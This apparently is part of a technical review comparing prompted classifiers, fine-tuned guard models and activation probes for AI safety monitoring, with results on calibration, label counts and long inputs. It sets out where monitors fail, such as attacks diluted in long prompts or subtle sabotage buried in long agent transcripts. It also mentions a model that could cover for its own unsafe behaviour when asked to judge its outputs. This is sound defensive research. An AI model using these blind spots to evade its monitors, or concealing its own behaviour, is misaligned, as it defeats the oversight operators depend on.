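| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column look low because each prompt contained several policies and the model had to be right about all of them. With five policies, a model that had an independent 86% chance of being right about each would score 47%. Training raised the 20b model's score by 11.5 points on the internal test and by about 4 on the public datasets. The internal test uses OpenAI's own policies and labels, which are presumably closer to the training data. Without this training, gpt-5-thinking roughly matched the trained 20b model on the internal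 test and beat it on ToxicChat.

*CoPE* (2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that also classifies content according to a supplied policy. On its developers' own hate-speech set, it had an F1 of 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o (2024). On Ethos, a public set, both had an F1 of 84%, but GPT-4o had higher precision (91% against 80%) and lower recall (78% against 88%). A different threshold could account for much of that difference.

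### Guards and general models on the same items

Hu ran four guard models from 2024 on the Safety-Flag items, leaving out the Ethics set because content guards aren't meant to judge everyday morality. Each guard used its own prompt format, and the general-purpose models used the zero-shot prompt. All four guards had lower false-alarm rates than the general models' average of 33%. The guards were also better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general models. The 0.13 average excludes datasets that overlapped with a guard's training data.

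The average of 33% makes prompting look worse than it usually is, because Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 82% of the benign items. Without that model, the average would be 23%. Comparing each guard with a general model from the same family is more informative. WildGuard is built on Mistral-7B, Llama Guard 3 on Llama-3.1-8B and ShieldGemma on Gemma-2-9B. The general models' figures here are averages of Hu's results on the six remaining datasets.

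| General model | False alarms | Misses | Guard model | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 11% | WildGuard | 13% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 9% | Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 8% | ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% |

WildGuard had a third as many false alarms as Mistral and no more misses. Moving Mistral's threshold couldn't have achieved this. WildGuard's training data overlapped with one of the six datasets, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gain. Two other guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, had far fewer false alarms but missed many more harmful items (34.5% and 50.2%). The fourth guard, Aegis, had a false-alarm rate of 19% and a miss rate of 17%.

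Some of those misses come from narrower policies. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the model missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14. Its policy does cover hate speech, and *CoPE* reports that it caught 98% of the hate speech violations in the developers' own set, though only 68% of its flags were right. Lowering the guards' thresholds might also prevent some of the misses, but Hu gives error rates at only one threshold.

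Larger prompted models come close to the best guard, WildGuard. Qwen2.5-32B had a false-alarm rate of about 20% and a miss rate of 9% on the same six datasets. WildGuard did slightly better overall with less than a quarter of the parameters. The newest prompted model, gpt-5.4-mini (2026), had a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 19% on all seven datasets. Hu didn't test a full-sized frontier model.

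### Overconfidence after training

Guard models may be better calibrated than small general models, but their confidence is still unreliable. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. On ordinary inputs, their average expected calibration error ranged from 14% to 29% for user prompts and from 11% to 28% for model responses. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

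A few of the datasets contain only harmful requests, and a high ECE on those mainly reflects harmful requests that the classifier confidently labeled safe. Llama Guard's ECE was 68% on HarmBench, one of these datasets, compared with 9% on OpenAI's moderation set.

Liu and colleagues also tried three corrections, including temperature scaling. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and used that temperature on every dataset. This reduced average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, mostly by one to three points, but made little difference on prompts.

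Contextual calibration uses only the guard's output on a blank item, so it needs no labelled data. On prompts, it reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) by up to three percentage points for five of the six guards that can classify prompts. On responses, it increased the average ECE for seven of the nine guards. The ECE of MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated, rose from 11% to 33%.

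WildGuard was the exception on prompts, where its average ECE rose from 14% to 24%. It gave a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, and a well-trained guard should be confident about this because a blank message is harmless. But the correction used that probability to lower WildGuard's threshold for flagging from 0.5 to 0.005, which almost any real message could cross. Its ECE fell to nearly zero on the two sets of purely harmful requests but rose from 34% to 59% on OpenAI's moderation set.

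Batch calibration did no better. On a dataset with only harmful items, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 8% to 25%. None of the corrections was reliable across guards and datasets, so operators of guard models need labelled items from their own traffic just as much as operators of prompted classifiers do.

Liu and colleagues also found that guards instructed to judge a model's response sometimes judge the request as well. They gave three versions of Llama Guard blank responses to judge. After harmless requests, the guards gave "safe" an average probability of about 63%. After harmful requests, this fell to between 16% and 29%, although a blank response can't be harmful.

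### Training on one task and monitoring another

Martin and Roger studied this problem directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on one task and then changing the prompt. They trained the models on synthetic conversations labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack, then tested them on AI agents' transcripts with a zero-shot prompt about side tasks, sabotage and evasion of oversight.

Training on the cyber conversations improved AUROC by 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. The test transcripts came from environments that neither kind of training had used. Of the training tasks tried, cyberattacks were the closest in subject to agent misbehaviour, and training on chemical weapons or film reviews helped less. Adding cyber conversations to a set of agent transcripts also helped, even when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1. This is useful to an operator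 who has many examples of an old kind of misuse and few of a new one.

Training also made the verdicts less sensitive to the prompt. Performance stayed the same when Martin and Roger reworded the criteria or replaced "1" and "0" with "yes" and "no", and the trained model's verdicts were more consistent across these formats than the untrained model's. Although the training covered only one-token answers about cyberattacks, it raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when the model reasoned before answering.

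However, the trained models sometimes followed the rule they had learned instead of the one in the prompt. Martin and Roger call one form of this "overflowing". A model trained to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation under the same prompt. The harmless conversations in its training set were about legitimate security work, so a rule that flagged anything harmful would have predicted the labels about as well as one that flagged only cyberattacks.

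The other form, sticking, appears when the prompt changes but the conversations don't. Martin and Roger asked a model trained on cyber harm whether the user was French. It kept answering "yes" for cyberattacks, although it had answered correctly before training. An operator who edits a fine-tuned monitor's policy could have the same problem without noticing, because the monitor would still give plausible verdicts.

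Later training on general instructions largely repaired both failures, with only a slight drop in performance on the original task. The order matters because the training loss is usually averaged over all tokens. In one experiment, 3,000 classification items contributed one token each, the verdict, while 200,000 instruction examples contributed about 800 million. If the two kinds of data are shuffled together, the verdicts hardly affect the average. Either doing all the classification training first or multiplying the loss on the verdicts by 125 avoided this problem.

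These results suggest that a developer could add classification data to a general model's training instead of maintaining a separate guard model. Training on 42,000 cyber items did not change Qwen3-8B's scores on two general benchmarks. But the experiments covered few tasks, and nearly all used Qwen3 models. The synthetic conversations also avoided grey areas, so it is unclear how well the classification skill transfers to borderline cases.

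### Specialist fields

A general guard can miss harm that only a specialist would recognise. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help misleading people about risk.

A 7-billion-parameter guard model was trained on 56,653 items. About 20,000 of these concerned finance, medicine or law, and GPT-4o wrote their prompts based on 2,646 technical terms. The table shows F1 for these three fields on the study's test set.

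| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| ExpGuard without specialist data | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The specialist data accounts for nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on prompts. On responses, it adds less than a point, so most of the lead there must come from something else in the training. The test items came from the same process as the training items, which favours ExpGuard.

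Choi and colleagues didn't include a prompted general-purpose model in the comparison, but they used three (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) to label the data, with instructions to reason before choosing a category. They kept an item only if at least two of the models chose the same category. When colleagues with banking experience checked the finance labels in the test set, chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. The experts were checking existing labels, which tends to raise agreement, and the researchers had already removed items on which no two models agreed. Even so, a group of prompted models from 2024 and 2025 may well have been more accurate in these fields than most of the guards in the table.

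### Very small classifiers

The main attraction of training is that it can make a very small model good enough. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters. The classifier is an encoder, so it doesn't generate text, and each token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. The input lists the possible labels, each after a special marker, followed by the text to judge. The model processes the whole input once, and a small network then turns the activations at each marker into a logit for the label that follows it.

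For a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", the loss is the same as in Martin and Roger's training. An item can belong to several harm categories at once, so there each category has its own yes-or-no loss:

loss = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here, p is the model's probability for a category, and y is 1 if the item belongs to it and 0 if it doesn't. Early versions were overconfident, so Zaratiana and colleagues added a term that discourages extreme probabilities.

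GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on responses. The best of six guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters scored 89.4 and 84.1. On a short text, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B, which writes out a structured answer. ShieldGemma-27B, which generates only one token, took 85 milliseconds. Much of GLiGuard's speed advantage over Qwen3Guard-8B therefore comes from not writing text.

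GLiGuard's average scores don't reflect its weakness on harmless content that looks harmful. On responses from XSTest, it had an F1 of 74, compared with 95 for WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as an unsolved problem. GLiGuard can combine only the tasks and labels it was trained on, so unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, it can't apply a new policy.

### How many labels training needs

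No study seems to compare trained and prompted classifiers on a single safety policy as the number of labels grows from a handful to tens of thousands. The number of labels at which training overtakes prompting has to be inferred from separate studies, and it depends heavily on how good the prompted model is.

With fewer than ten labels, prompting a capable model is usually better than fine-tuning a classifier. Bonagiri and colleagues compared the two approaches on hate speech, using eight examples for each. GPT-4o-mini reached 94% accuracy, while two small trained classifiers designed to learn from few examples reached 87% and 89%.

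Fine-tuning can outperform prompting with as few as five examples if the prompted model is weak. *AfriHate* (2025) covers hateful and abusive posts in 15 African languages. SetFit, a method for fine-tuning small models on few examples, had an average macro-F1 of 43 with five examples and 46 with ten. Mistral-7B (2023), prompted with the same numbers of examples, scored 39 and 41.

Classifiers fine-tuned on small training sets have mixed results against a stronger prompted model. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compares a small model fine-tuned on ten examples per class with zero-shot GPT-4 on tasks unrelated to safety. The fine-tuned model was more than 5% better on two tasks, about equal at recognising what users wanted, and useless for judging sentiment. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025), a 180-million-parameter classifier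 trained on 200 labelled prompts still improved by 4% to 5% when it was also trained on unlabelled ones.

Fine-tuned classifiers do better than prompted ones where labels are plentiful. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025) compares a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama with a 70-billion-parameter Llama prompted with five exemplars. On the three categories with the most data, the fine-tuned model's average accuracy was 0.86 and the prompted model's was 0.835. The gap was larger on violence and hate, where they scored 0.99 and 0.85. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that a trained 4-billion-parameter model clearly beat the same model prompted zero-shot on hate speech. None of the few-shot prompts tested matched the zero-shot prompt.

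Fine-tuned classifiers don't always outperform prompted ones. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B prompted with 10 to 20 selected examples beat a small fine-tuned model by 1% at classifying software requirements. But OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks.

As a rough guide, prompting is the better choice with fewer than about ten labeled examples, and training a classifier usually works better with several thousand. In between, an operator would have to test both. Most of the prompted models in these comparisons are small or date from 2024 or earlier, so training would probably need more examples to overtake a 2026 frontier model.

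Besides the number of labels, the choice between training and prompting depends on traffic and how often the policy changes. Training makes most sense when the policy is stable and traffic is heavy, because a small classifier can check every message for less than a large prompted model. Prompting is better suited to a policy that changes often, partly because the model has no old rule trained into its weights that could override an edit to the prompt.

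The two methods work well together, since a prompted model can label the data used to train a classifier. Martin and Roger had Qwen3 label transcripts by reasoning about them, trained it to give the same verdicts in one token, and repeated this five times. Without any human labels, the model performed almost as well as one trained on the true labels. An operator could do the same with a prompted monitor that is accurate but too slow, though the trained classifier would also learn any systematic mistakes in the monitor's verdicts.

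## Comparison with probes on a model's activations

Even a very small fine-tuned classifier has to process every message from scratch, whereas a probe reuses activations the monitored model has already computed.

### From activations to a score

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B (2024), each list holds 8,192 numbers. A linear probe takes the lists from one layer, multiplies each number by a trained weight and adds up the results, which gives every token a score. It then averages the token scores and puts the average through a sigmoid, the same function that turns the difference between two label words' logits into a score from 0 to 1:

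score = σ((1/n) Σₜ w·aₜ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here, aₜ is the list for token t, n is the number of tokens, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b by minimising −ln P(correct label), the same loss as for a fine-tuned classifier, but it adjusts only about 8,000 numbers instead of billions and leaves the language model unchanged. A probe doesn't answer in words, so the operator doesn't need to correct for a bias toward "A" or "yes".

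An average counts every token equally. An attention probe has one list of weights, v, for scoring the tokens and another, q, for deciding how much each token counts:

score = σ(Σₜ cₜ (v·aₜ)), where cₜ = e^(q·aₜ) / Σⱼ e^(q·aⱼ)

Suppose a message has five tokens. The first three score −1, and the last two, "launder" and "money", score 4 each. The plain average is 1, which gives a final score of σ(1) = 0.73. If q·a is 0 for the first three tokens and 2 for the last two, the last two together get 83% of the weight. The weighted average is then 3.2, and the final score is 0.96.

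The weighting can also go wrong. For one message in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the probe gave the word "jammer" a high score but put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so it rated the message as low-stakes.

An attention probe can run while the model is still generating text. Kramár and colleagues point out that the probe doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens, because its query and value vectors, q and v, stay the same throughout. It can keep running totals for the numerator and denominator of the weighted average and add each new token's contribution to both.

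### What makes probes cheap, and what they require

By McKenzie and colleagues' formulas for estimating computation, an attention probe needs about 16 million arithmetic operations for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B (2024) takes about 16 trillion, a million times as many, and prompting Llama-3.3-70B takes 140 trillion. The probe's figure excludes the computation needed to produce the activations.

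Only someone who runs the monitored model can get this saving. A company that uses a commercial model through a text interface doesn't receive the activations. It could run a separate open-weight model over each conversation and probe that model, but this would require a full pass through a language model, which is most of the computation a one-token prompted classifier needs.

A probe is also tied to one layer of one model. If the developer releases a new version of the model, the old probe will generally not fit its activations, so someone has to train it again. Retraining is quick if the labelled texts still exist. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single graphics processor, once they had stored the activations. A prompted classifier works from the text, so it can stay the same when the monitored model changes.

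### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as when a user asks for medical advice. This category is broader than harmful requests. They used GPT-4o (2024) to generate about 8,000 training texts and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

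The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical transcripts, mental health discussions and attempts in several languages to provoke harmful answers. They again used GPT-4o to label the data and kept only clear cases, half of them high-stakes.

On these unfamiliar datasets, an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916. The prompted models were zero-shot, and the paper gives two conflicting averages for some of them. Llama-3.1-8B scored either 0.877 or 0.916, and Llama-3.3-70B either 0.929 or 0.970. The probe therefore matched or slightly beat the smaller prompted model, and the larger one beat the probe by 0.01 to 0.05. The probe also beat a fine-tuned classifier with 12 billion parameters but did slightly worse than one with 8 billion.

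Letting the prompted models reason first raised the AUROC of Gemma-3-12B (2025) from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.970 to 0.928. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) scored 0.960 with reasoning.

The probe's disadvantage was larger at the low false-alarm rates that matter for a filter. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

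The test may favour the probe because it was trained and tested on GPT-4o's judgements of what counts as "high-stakes", while the prompted models had to classify conversations without a definition of the term. A written definition might have helped them. GPT-4o's labels do seem reasonable, since human annotators agreed with them 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time.

In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the setting where the monitor will run raised the probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of any prompted model. These results come from the four datasets that had separate training examples.

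The 32 examples were added to the 8,000 synthetic ones. A probe trained on the 32 alone did much worse, so this isn't evidence that a few dozen labels are enough to train a probe. The prompted models didn't receive any of the labels as exemplars, and the other classifiers weren't fine-tuned on them. The comparison therefore shows that local labels help a probe, but not that a probe uses them better than the other methods would.

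### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also compared their three prompted Gemini classifiers for cyberattack requests with probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, including 1,928 short attack requests labelled by security experts and 1,206 ordinary prompts. They don't mention any examples in the classification prompt, so the study compares probes trained on thousands of labels with classifiers given written instructions.

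Each probe used activations from a layer halfway through the model. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on separate validation data. They selected a design called a max of rolling means attention probe for further tests. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average.

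The main measure is a weighted average of error rates on several kinds of test data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The table shows this overall error alongside the error rates on short inputs. The overall error also includes results on long conversations and attempts to evade detection, which account for some of the differences.

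| Monitor | Overall weighted error | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Misses, attack requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| Probe with the lowest error among the rolling designs | 2.50% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
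| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. On short inputs, it missed the same share of attacks as prompted Flash and raised half as many false alarms on harmless security questions. The percentages for those questions are consistent with a set of only 149, so the false-alarm comparison is rough. On ordinary prompts, the probe raised more than twice as many false alarms as Flash, about 7,000 per million prompts compared with 3,000.

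The error bars are wide enough that the order of the top few monitors could easily change. For a probe, they show how much the result might differ if the researchers repeated the 100 training runs and chose again. For a prompted model, they reflect only the limited size of the test set. Kramár and colleagues didn't choose the probe with 2.50% error because its error bars were much wider than those of the probe they selected.

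The paper's text states that this probe outperforms all the language models, but prompted Flash and Pro do better in its table. In a second table, where misses are weighted one fifth as heavily, the probe scores 0.95%, slightly worse than Pro's 0.94% but better than Flash. The selected probe scores 0.88%, better than every language model in that table. Overall, the best probes seem to have been about as accurate as prompted Flash and Pro, and more accurate than Flash Lite.

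The change of weights favours the probe because the researchers could choose a new threshold for it. The new threshold cut the probe's false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% and raised its misses on short attacks from 8.6% to 16.7%. The prompted models had no threshold to adjust, so their error rates did not change.

The probe's design affected the error more than random variation between training runs did. In typical runs, the best design had an error of 2.5% and the plain linear probe 6.4%, largely because the linear probe failed on long inputs. Choosing the best of 100 runs instead of a typical one reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Kramár and colleagues also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best of these had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable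 from the selected probe's.

Google has since used these findings to deploy probes against cyberattack requests in Gemini. This is good evidence that probes are practical for a developer with security experts, thousands of labels and full access to the model, but weaker evidence that they are practical for an operator with a dozen examples.

### Exemplars or training data

An operator with only a handful of labelled texts can put them in a prompt or train a probe on them. In *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared the two using GPT-J (2021). They used the same labelled texts as exemplars in a few-shot prompt and as training data for several kinds of probe. They also probed the model after placing the text in a template that named the task, with or without one exemplar per class. The table shows accuracy on offensive tweets, using the best of five kinds of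 probe in each case.

| Method | 8 labels | 16 labels | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 73.2% | 73.0% | – |
| Probe on the tweet alone | 51.7% | 58.5% | 80.7% |
| Probe on the tweet in a template | 63.1% | 65.1% | 82.7% |
| Probe on the template with two exemplars | 72.4% | 71.7% | 82.8% |

With 8 or 16 labelled examples, putting them in a prompt worked far better than training an ordinary probe on them. Probe training has to find the right direction in activations with thousands of dimensions, and eight tweets can differ in many ways unrelated to offensiveness. A prompted model can use what it already learned about the word "offensive". However, the full training set didn't fit in the prompt, and probes easily outperformed few-shot prompting once they had enough data.

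The scores on this dataset are less impressive than they look, because 620 of the 860 tweets in the public version of the test set are harmless, and a program that always answered "not offensive" would be 72% accurate. But the pattern also holds on average over 11 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. With four labels per class, few-shot prompting averaged 63%, the best plain probe 54%, and the best probe with exemplars in its prompt 69%.

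Putting exemplars in the prompt when using a probe brings back some of the weaknesses of few-shot prompts. With two exemplars in the prompt, probe accuracy on film reviews ranged from 55% to 85% depending on which two were chosen. The worst pair included a mislabelled review.

*In-Context Probing* (Amini and Ciaramita, 2023) compared probes with few-shot prompts on FLAN-T5 (2022), a family of models trained to follow instructions. The probes used activations from a prompt that contained an instruction and a tweet but no exemplars. From around 40 labelled tweets, they detected hate speech at least as well as few-shot prompts at every model size. The few-shot prompts did best with about three exemplars on average across the study's tasks and could hardly include more than ten before the text became too long for the model.

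The probes also depended less on the wording of the instruction. Amini and Ciaramita wrote five versions, such as "is there something bad in the tweet?" and "does the following tweet contain hate speech?". Few-shot results varied considerably between versions, while the probes' results hardly changed. Each probe was trained with the instruction it would later use, so these results don't show that an operator can reword the prompt without retraining the probe.

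With 200 labels, probes matched or beat fine-tuning on this task. The probe's macro-F1 was 73.0 and the fine-tuned model's 71.0 on the largest model (11 billion parameters), compared with 65.7 and 55.4 on the smallest (80 million). Fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, so it can easily overfit a small training set.

### Asking the question before probing

Much of this evidence comes from models that are weak by current standards. A stronger model can often apply a policy without any examples, so labelled examples have less to add, whether they are put in the prompt or used to train a probe. Tillman and Mossing studied this with GPT-4o at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). Their moderation tests used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content.

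The paper's main method, prompted probing, adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence. A linear probe then classifies the passage using the model's activations at the last token, just before the model would say "Yes" or "No", rather than the answer itself. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that point, so the probe needs fewer labeled examples to find it. Prompted probes clearly outperformed ordinary ones when labels were scarce, but the gap narrowed as the number of labels grew.

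Probes needed a substantial number of labels to beat GPT-4o's own zero-shot answer on moderation, but they did much better at detecting the model's own factual errors. Adding the zero-shot answer to a prompted probe did not improve on the better of the two.

The researchers also put between 1 and 32 randomly chosen exemplars in the prompt. This didn't improve the model's answer, and on harassment and violence, adding more exemplars tended to make it worse. Probes kept improving with more labels. This comparison is the closest to a real safety monitor, and it favours training a probe once there are enough labels to beat the zero-shot answer. With only a few labels, neither adding exemplars nor training a probe had a clear advantage over the zero-shot answer.

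Better exemplars might have changed the result. Many of the passages were hundreds of tokens long, so 32 of them would have made a very long prompt, and choosing exemplars at random is a weak method. Tillman and Mossing also put little effort into wording the zero-shot prompt and didn't let the model reason. A newer model with a careful prompt would probably be harder for the probes to beat. They also mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on more data, roughly matched or slightly beat their best methods.

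Prompted probing loses most of the compute savings of probes, since the model has to process the conversation again in a new format. Putting the question at the end reduces the extra compute when there are many policies, because the model can process the passage once, store the computation and reuse it for each question. Ten policies then require one long pass and ten very short ones, instead of ten long passes. Asking the question before the passage as well helped only slightly more.

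Tillman and Mossing also warn that if a model had learned to hide unsafe behaviour, asking it to judge its own outputs could prompt it to cover for itself. An ordinary probe adds no question, so it gives the model no such cue.

### When harmful examples are rare

Operators seldom have equal numbers of harmful and benign examples. They may have three or four transcripts in which an AI agent misbehaved and thousands in which it didn't. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested probes for spam and dishonesty in this situation. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on many negatives worked better on average than training on equal numbers of each.

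A probe can learn what normal traffic looks like from thousands of benign examples, and each extra example adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the probe. A few-shot prompt can't easily do the same, because thousands of benign examples would make it enormously long and could bias the model towards passing everything.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write variations on the positive examples. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many variations made the probes worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples, which is encouraging for monitoring frontier models, although spam is much easier to detect than subtle sabotage.

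Prompting a capable model is the sensible starting point when an operator has fewer than about ten harmful examples, as it was in the comparison with fine-tuning. With several dozen harmful examples and access to activations, training a probe and comparing it with the prompt becomes worthwhile. Benign examples are useful in either case, because an operator can use them alone to set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate.

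## Long, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Most of the error rates so far come from short items similar to those each classifier was built for. In use, a classifier also receives million-token prompts, unusual phrasing and text written to evade it. This difference between development and deployment inputs is called distribution shift. It affects prompted classifiers, fine-tuned classifiers and probes differently, so the best classifier for ordinary messages may not be the best for long, unusual or adversarial ones.

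### A short attack in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors for cyberattack requests on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Nearly all of each prompt was code, and the harmful prompts also contained a short attack request. The researchers trained the probes in the table only on short inputs, except for one attention probe that they also trained on long ones.

| Monitor | Misses, short attacks | Misses, attacks in long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
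|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Flash and Pro did no worse on long prompts than on short ones, but Flash Lite, the smallest of the three, missed more than half of the long attacks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe would have missed 7, Flash 14 and Flash Lite 128. The difference between the probe and Flash could be due to chance, but Flash Lite missed too many more for chance to explain.

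The linear probe failed because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose ordinary tokens score −1 and the 100 tokens of an attack score 4 each. In a 200-token message, the average is 1.5 and the final score is 0.82. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9994 and the final score is 0.27, the same to two decimal places as if the attack weren't there. In general, an attack of k tokens in a prompt of n tokens shifts the average by

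(k/n) × (attack token score − ordinary token score)

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but this helps only if the difference is extreme. If each attack token counts e² (about 7.4) times as much as an ordinary one, the attack still gets less than 0.1% of the total weight. For the attack to get half the weight, each of its tokens would have to count about 9,000 times as much as an ordinary one, and training on short messages does not require a probe to learn such a ratio. Training on long inputs fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much.

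The selected probe scores each input by its highest ten-token average, so text outside that window can't lower an attack's score. However, longer inputs contain more windows, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. The probe's false-alarm rate was 0.7% on short ordinary prompts and 1.2% on long ones. Another design, which uses the highest-scoring single tokens instead of windows, caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

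Operators of prompted classifiers face the same trade-off if they cut a long input into pieces and flag it when any piece is flagged. With k pieces, a false-alarm rate of f per piece and independent errors, the false-alarm rate for the whole input is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If each piece has a 0.1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, an input of 100 pieces has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors on pieces of the same document are probably correlated, which would make the true figure somewhat lower.

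### Few-shot detection in long lists

Kramár and colleagues do not mention any examples in their prompts. The clearest few-shot evidence on length comes from *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025). Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B (all 2024 versions) a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The prompt contained a definition and one worked example, a list of four sentences with the correct answer. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for Qwen and Mistral.

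To measure dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. All three models then found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and their precision also fell. Adding harmless sentences lowers the base rate, which explains some of the fall in precision but not the rise in misses.

Given one sentence at a time, with four exemplars, the models had the opposite problem and flagged too many. Llama flagged 37% of a set of Wikipedia comments, though only 11% were toxic. It caught 98% of the toxic ones, but fewer than a third of its flags were right. Given a list, the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful but doesn't provide enough evidence to identify which.

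The models usually did best when the harmful sentences were at the beginning of the list and worst when they were at the end. They also missed more implied abuse than open abuse. Even when Qwen was given single sentences from a test set balanced between offensive and harmless ones, it caught 87% of the openly offensive sentences and 59% of those with implied abuse.

These lists were random, unconnected sentences, so a real forum discussion could be easier or harder. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also didn't vary the number of worked examples, so the study doesn't show whether more or longer ones would reduce the misses.

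### Long agent transcripts and conversations

Larger and newer models also miss more in long inputs, at least when the harm is subtle. Martin and Roger (*Classifier Context Rot*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 look for subtly dangerous actions in the transcripts of coding agents. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when the actions appeared on their own. Repeating the instructions at intervals through the transcript partly helped.

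This seems to conflict with the good results of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on prompts of similar length. The results probably differ because a request for help with a cyberattack stands out in the middle of a code library, while a subtly dangerous command looks like the work around it. *Classifier Context Rot* also reports modest gains from training on transcripts, but attributes them mainly to the model becoming more sensitive to commands that look out of place. Such training might therefore do little for real monitoring.

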